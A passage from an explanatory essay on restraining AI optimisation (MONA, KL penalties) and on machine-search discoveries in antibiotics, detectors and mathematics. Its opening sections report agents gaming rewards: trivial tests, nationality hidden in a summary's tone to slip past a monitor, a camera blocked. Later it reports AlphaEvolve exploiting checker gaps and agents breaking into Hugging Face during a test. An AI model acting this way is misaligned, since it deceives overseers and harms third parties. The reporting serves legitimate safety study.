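In another experiment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training hid the information in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses, it reported a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while for an otherwise identical English teacher it warned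 of "very little disposable income". It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever penalized it. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its performance.

The third test was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one block, as intended. The researchers then added errors to the approval. When the approval was poor, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, some planning distances gave good performance without tampering.

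A fourth test was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What approval leaves out

In the programming and loan tasks, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward than models trained the ordinary way, but lost nothing the designers wanted. The ordinary models earned the extra reward by writing trivial tests and secretly encoding applicants' nationalities. None of the experiments included a surprising strategy that was also good, so they can't show how often MONA would rule one out.

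Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would sometimes rule out useful novel solutions. They say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because people didn't foresee the move's value. They proposed the method for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

MONA can still improve on an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the case where the approval for an action equals the reward the expert would expect to earn by taking over after it. The agent can then choose the best next step at every point and does at least as well as the expert overall, which they describe as a one-step improvement.

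Discoveries that need two new steps are harder. Suppose the usual drug helps 40% of patients. A new molecule helps 10% on its own, but 90% with a coating that the expert doesn't know about. If the agent picked the molecule, the expert would expect it to help only 10%, so the agent learns to pick the usual drug. An agent under ordinary training could discover the better treatment by trying the molecule and the coating together, though it would also try combinations that harm patients.

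A more generous overseer could approve a step whenever its usefulness is clear, even if the overseer couldn't complete the plan. Farquhar and colleagues think this will often be the right approach, because people find it easier to judge a plan than to come up with one. This overseer would allow a new molecule if scientists could see why it might work, so MONA is then less restrictive than a planner that allows only familiar steps. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why.

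The overseer has to base approval on predictions, because basing it on results brings the problem back. In a version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to reveal nationality through its tone. This restriction is awkward for drug development, where doctors trust trial results more than predictions. An overseer could use earlier trials to judge the next step, but couldn't reward the agent for a molecule because a later trial had succeeded.

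MONA also doesn't help when a single action can fool the overseer. A programming agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. Choosing a toxic molecule that looks harmless would be a similar case, since it takes only one step.

### Why a KL penalty can fail where it matters most

To apply a KL penalty, designers need to know how likely the trusted policy is to take each action. They usually estimate this by training an imitator on examples of trusted behavior, as developers of language models do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that substituting an imitator for the trusted policy can remove most of the penalty's protection in situations the imitator hasn't seen.

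Suppose a doctor would never prescribe a certain poison. A limited number of prescriptions can't establish this, so an imitator trained on them gives the poison a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that prescribes the poison once in every 1,000 cases then matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty for diverging from it. If designers could measure the system's distance from the doctor instead, the penalty would be infinite.

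The imitator's uncertainty is greatest after an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the doctor behaves normally until some event E, then does whatever most raises the system's score. Every example from before E fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the truth. Cohen and Hutter's doom models use the same property to make an agent cautious, but here it means that score-raising actions after E could pass as plausible imitation of the doctor.

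If it takes 20 extra bits to describe the switch in behavior, the imitator must give the switching hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the original. Once E occurs, the system can pursue the score almost without restraint while adding about 20 bits to the total KL divergence, or 0.00002 bits per action over a million actions. In a familiar game of Go, the same 20 bits would allow only one move as surprising as move 37. The penalty can therefore permit a bad strategy in a strange setting even when it is strict enough to block a good idea in a familiar one.

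More examples don't help much. Cohen and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on how many examples the imitator has seen or how safe the trusted policy is, as long as E is new and easy to describe. They also prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly over time. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

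Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in a real one. They used Mixtral, an open language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained an agent to take over the teacher's part. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive another model judged the reply to be. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation to about 14 bits in some runs and 29 in others.

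The agent learned to stay silent. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silence also left room for more replies within the length limit. The agent used much of its budget near the start to establish this pattern, then needed little more of it to continue. With the larger budget, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Making the conversations longer on the same budget didn't reduce the share of empty turns.

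In comparisons of paired conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, chose the original Mixtral teacher over the agent with the smaller budget 85% of the time, and over the one with the larger budget 89% of the time. Even a fairly tight budget did not keep the agent's behavior close to a normal teacher's. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 such conversations in Mixtral's training data would have a teacher who kept responding with silence.

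The experiment supports the claim that simple behavior uses little of a KL budget measured against an imitator, even when the people it imitates would hardly ever behave that way. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the researchers varied the budget and the length of the conversation but not how unusual the conversation was. They kept only six trained agents after discarding one that hadn't learned to earn much reward. As with MONA, the surprising strategy was a bad one, so the experiment can't show whether a KL budget would also let a system find something new and useful.

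### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps several plausible hypotheses about the trusted person, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose one hypothesis about a doctor assigns a 90% chance to drug X and 10% to drug Y, and another assigns the reverse. The imitator chooses each drug 10% of the time and asks the doctor the other 80%. In a familiar case where both hypotheses agree, it doesn't need to ask.

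With high probability, the true hypothesis always remains on the list, so the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted person would. A KL penalty towards this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one towards the person, even after unprecedented events. The chance that the imitator asks for help also falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it.

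The remedy also brings back the obstacle to novelty. If the trusted person would never take some action, the imitator assigns it zero probability, and no finite KL budget allows the system to take it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit a superhuman system, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance. Such a system could give a patient an untested molecule only if its doctors sometimes would, or if it asked for help and a doctor chose to give the molecule.

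## The record of discoveries made by machine search

Machine searches have found new antibiotics, designs for scientific instruments and mathematical proofs. The people who ran these searches fixed some features of the answer, left the rest free, and tested each candidate before using it. They did not use quantilizers or mentors.

### Antibiotics that had to be unfamiliar

Bacteria that resist one antibiotic often resist others with a similar structure, so researchers looking for new antibiotics avoid molecules that resemble known ones. A conservative concept based on the structures of known antibiotics would favor those molecules. Only the effect has to be familiar, meaning that the bacteria die or stop growing while human cells survive.

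Stokes, Collins and colleagues took this approach in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They measured how well 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products, stopped *E. coli* from growing, then trained a neural network to predict the result from a molecule's structure. *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* gives the count before the team removed duplicates, 2,560, and adds that 120 of the molecules were active.

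The network ranked a library of 6,111 existing drugs and drug candidates. The team tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped the bacteria. Only 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked molecules did. To choose among the 51, the team looked for molecules that were structurally unlike other antibiotics and had no apparent toxicity, according to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*. They chose one that other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment and named it halicin.

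Chemists often measure how similar two molecules are by listing the small structural features of each and dividing the number they share by the number of distinct features in the pair. If two molecules have 30 features each and share 20, they have 40 distinct features between them, so their similarity is 20/40 = 0.5. Halicin's similarity to metronidazole, the closest known antibiotic, was about 0.21.

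Even so, halicin is not entirely new. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that the existing antibiotics metronidazole and nitrofurantoin also carry a nitro group on a five-membered ring. A chemist who looked only at that part of the molecule might have called halicin familiar, so the level of description matters here, as it did for the cure.

Halicin kills bacteria in a more unusual way. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, it destroys the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which conventional antibiotics don't do. The network had learned only which chemical structures were associated with bacterial death. Nobody had specified a new mechanism, but the requirement that halicin's structure differ from those of conventional antibiotics made one more likely.

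In a second search, the team applied the network to more than 107 million molecules from an online database. They picked 23 that scored highly and had a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic, and 8 of these were active. (Halicin came from the library of existing drugs, although some later reviews credit this larger search with finding it.) The success rate was 35%, compared with 52% for the 99 molecules in the first search. The drop is consistent with the usual tendency of a learned score to become less reliable far from its training data. It is weak evidence, though, because 23 molecules is a small sample and the team counted a molecule as active if it worked against any of several species.

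Both searches ranked molecules on a fixed list instead of adjusting a molecule to raise its score. The network's mistakes also harmed nobody, because the molecules were first tested on bacteria in a dish. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* reports that halicin then worked in mice against *Clostridium difficile* and a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists every standard drug.

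### Molecules that no library contained

Halicin existed before the search began, but in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Collins and colleagues had programs invent molecules. In one search, aimed at the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, they first looked for a promising fragment and then had the programs build complete molecules around it. In the other, aimed at *Staphylococcus aureus*, the programs could build any molecule that obeyed the basic rules of chemistry.

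*Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* reports totals of more than 36 million molecules generated, 24 tested and 7 active. MIT's August 2025 announcement of the work breaks these totals down by search.

| Stage | Gonorrhoea search | *S. aureus* search |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments screened | about 45 million | not used |
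| Fragments predicted to be active | nearly 4 million | not used |
| Fragments left after removing those that looked toxic, chemically troublesome or too much like existing antibiotics | about 1 million | not used |
| Complete molecules generated | about 7 million | over 29 million |
| Left after computer screening | about 1,000 | about 90 |
| Made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Active against the target bacterium | 1 | 6 |
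| Lead molecule | NG1 | DN1 |

The chemists chose 80 of the 1,000 molecules in the gonorrhoea search and asked commercial suppliers to make them, but the suppliers could make only two. Known methods of synthesis limited this final group much more than any safety rule did.

The team checked twice for harm to human cells. Before making any molecules, they used models to predict each candidate's toxicity to three kinds of human cell, and discarded those that looked dangerous. They then tested the finished molecules for *selective* activity, meaning that a dose that kills the bacteria leaves human cells largely unharmed. Neither step could detect damage that takes years to appear or affects only a few patients.

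NG1 reduced infection in mice with drug-resistant gonorrhoea. It interferes with a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane. Krishnan and colleagues developed DN1 against *S. aureus*, although the review calls it a gonorrhoea drug. DN1 reduced skin infections in mice with MRSA, a strain that resists many common antibiotics. It disrupts membranes more broadly than NG1 does.

The published evidence for both molecules still comes from tests in lab dishes and mice. When MIT announced them, a non-profit called Phare Bio was modifying them to prepare for further testing. Machine search has brought more molecules to this stage, and they resemble earlier ones less.

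### Standard parts in a trusted simulator

A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long arms and compares them when they return. A wave from two colliding black holes changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton. Physicists have improved these instruments for decades, mostly by refining one basic layout.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari's *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal publication 2025) describes a search for other layouts. The search starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other standard optical parts, each with adjustable settings. Setting a mirror to reflect nothing effectively removes it, so one grid contains an enormous number of possible instruments. A simulator that physicists already trusted calculates how faint a wave each instrument could detect. The search adjusts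 the settings so that the instrument can detect fainter waves, within limits on how much light the parts have to withstand.

The search found more than 50 designs that outperform a planned next-generation detector in simulation. Some looked strange at first, but the physicists later worked out why they perform well.

Here the parts and the laws of physics had to be familiar, but the arrangement could be new. The image generators similarly made new pictures from familiar patches, but here the simulator evaluates the whole instrument. An optical equivalent of the three-legged trousers would get a bad score even if every part looked normal.

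However, the same simulator both defines the goal and tests the designs. If it leaves out some source of noise, nothing steers the search away from designs that suffer from it, and the search may even favor them. The published designs exist only in simulation. Building one, or at least a small version of its unfamiliar part, would reveal such an error. A failure would waste money and time but pose little danger.

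### A circuit that used whatever was there

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did nearly the opposite. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he used a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He gave the search 100 cells and no clock, the regular signal that digital circuits normally use to keep time.

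The wiring took 1,800 bits to describe, so there were about 10^542 possible circuits. Thompson began with 50 random ones, loaded each onto the real chip and scored how differently it responded to the two tones. He then kept the better circuits, combined and altered their bits at random, and tested the results. After a few thousand rounds, he had a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

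Some of the cells in Thompson's circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held those cells at a fixed value. They were probably influencing their neighbors through some physical effect that chip designers normally try to suppress. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only across the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search.

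Thompson specified what the circuit had to do but almost nothing about how it should do it. His test showed only that the circuit worked on that part of that chip, at the temperatures in his laboratory. Anyone who wanted a circuit they could manufacture would call this a false acceptance, even though the circuit did exactly what the score measured.

A standard simulator of digital logic would have prevented the problem, because it contains no stray physical effects. It would also have excluded the circuit that Thompson found, which did the job with very few parts. The detector search was deliberately run in a simulator despite this limitation, so its designs can't depend on physics that the simulator omits, though they can depend on the simulator's errors. Thompson used no model, so his circuit avoided that risk, but it could depend on any accident of the real chip.

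He later improved the test instead of restricting the wiring. He scored each candidate on several chips held at different temperatures, and obtained circuits that worked across a much wider range of conditions. The new test ruled out circuits that worked only in narrow conditions, but still allowed designs unlike anything an engineer would draw. This worked because he had learned which conditions to vary by watching the first circuit fail.

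### A fixed statement and a free proof

Mathematicians can specify a result more exactly than chemists or engineers can. A proof of a particular statement may use any method, however strange, as long as every step follows from the ones before it, because a correct proof has no side effects inside mathematics that could make people regret accepting it. The remaining difficulty is checking that the proof is correct.

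*Lean* is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. The checker accepts any proof that follows the rules and rejects all others. It doesn't compare a proof with earlier ones or assess whether its ideas seem suspicious, so novel proofs face no penalty.

The largest test of this arrangement began on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

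OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

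That left 719 manuscripts. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, roughly 156 had been formalized and 216 had not. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% at the end of November, although OpenAI had said it would add more Lean versions.

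The formalized results deserve much more trust than the others. An argument that depends on a wrong sign would fail in Lean, so a formalized result is very unlikely to contain this kind of mistake. People have to check the other proofs by reading them, and the model can write much faster than experts can read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalized proofs contain errors that could be serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

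OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the group warned that its involvement does not validate them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The testing that would justify relying on most of the unformalized results has barely begun.

### The proof that Lean checked

With a formal proof, the risk of error is in the statement rather than the argument. Someone has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the checker can't verify that the translation means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0, and so a careless translation of a claim about differences can be provable even if the original claim is false.

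A related problem arose with OpenAI's best-known proof, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem that the company announced in September 2026. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalizing and verifying it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

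If he is right, the theorem holds, but nobody has formally checked the argument that people are reading, and it could contain an error that the Lean version avoids. That matters a good deal to readers who want to reuse the method, and less to those who want only to know that the result is true.

People may dispute what a proof achieves even when its written and formal versions agree. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof for about a month and then released it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, says the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. It also disputes OpenAI's description of one part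 as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, because the construction has no Higgs field.

This is one critic's view, and experts have had little time to read the document. But if the objection is correct, no improvement to Lean would have caught the problem. The proof could be flawless and still establish something other than what physicists wanted, just as a molecular smiley face can satisfy a badly specified goal.

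The checker also doesn't test whether an idea is new. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in the summer of 2026, with formal proofs in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This makes the results weaker evidence that a machine can find something unlike what people have already done, though it doesn't make the theorems false.

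### When the checker has gaps

Many mathematical searches look for an object, such as an especially dense packing of spheres, rather than a proof. A program scores each candidate, so the reliability of the score depends on the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, for such searches on 67 problems.

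AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, a checker runs and scores the new versions, and the best go on to the next round. In the mode the team used most, each program searches for an object instead of describing it directly, and it has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The team doesn't limit how strange a search method may be, because they can examine the object it finds.

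AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the problems it was given and improved on it in several. But the team also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited gaps in the checker instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the checker tested conditions at only some points, because a computer can't test infinitely many.

Suppose the task requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker looks only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) equals zero at all eleven points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere else in the range and falls as low as −1. A random function would hardly ever have this property, but a search is steered toward it when negative values improve the score. The team ran into a similar problem when the checker relied on a cheap language model, whose answers could be wrong.

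Georgiev and colleagues conclude that people need to design such checkers carefully. They also added stronger tests after the search for one family of problems, in which the task was to find small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every direction. In the version they studied, space is a finite grid with p points along each side, where p is prime, and lines that leave one side re-enter from the opposite side.

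They scored each construction on many large primes, so a trick that worked for only one prime would score badly. This is similar to Thompson's use of several chips. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. A second system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the formula is right, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

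Automatic checking failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a much deeper part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the sizes the computer had counted, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand. A checker that in principle accepts any valid proof may be unable to handle less familiar ones in practice, so people have to judge them.

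The four-dimensional construction closely resembled ones already in the literature, so it was less surprising than its proof. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at results that were already within reach but needed the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Advice from an expert in the problem almost always led to much better results.

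An object that exploits a bad checker wastes the mathematicians' time but does no other damage, because the programs can only compute. The same freedom is more dangerous when a system can act on the world. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents were given a task in a test and went on to break into the company Hugging Face.

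### The attempts that nobody published

A list of discoveries shows little about how often a search fails. Georgiev and colleagues are unusual in reporting every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier methods. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number of problems posed for OpenAI's October release at roughly 4,000. If each of the 372 groups of results came from one problem, the company published something on about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the unsolved problems too, which would let others see what kind of question the model can't answer.

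The company gave even less information about its ten results from the summer. It said each cost under $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) noted, didn't say how many attempts at that cost had found nothing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the October release also omitted the prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much help the model had, or repeat the work.

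Some announced discoveries turn out to be existing results. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the list's owner didn't know about. This literature search was useful, but it produced no new solutions.

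None of these systems is known to have used a conservative concept in the sense of the 2016 proposal, and better reporting wouldn't fill that gap in the record. The antibiotic teams rejected candidates for being too familiar. Krenn and colleagues restricted the parts, Thompson restricted almost nothing, and Lean accepts any valid proof.

The halicin data allow a rough guess about one such concept. If Stokes and colleagues had required a similarity of at least 0.4 to some known antibiotic, they would have rejected halicin, at about 0.21, and all eight active molecules from the larger search. A concept based on a molecule's effects on bacteria and human cells could have accepted all nine, but only after the team had tested them.
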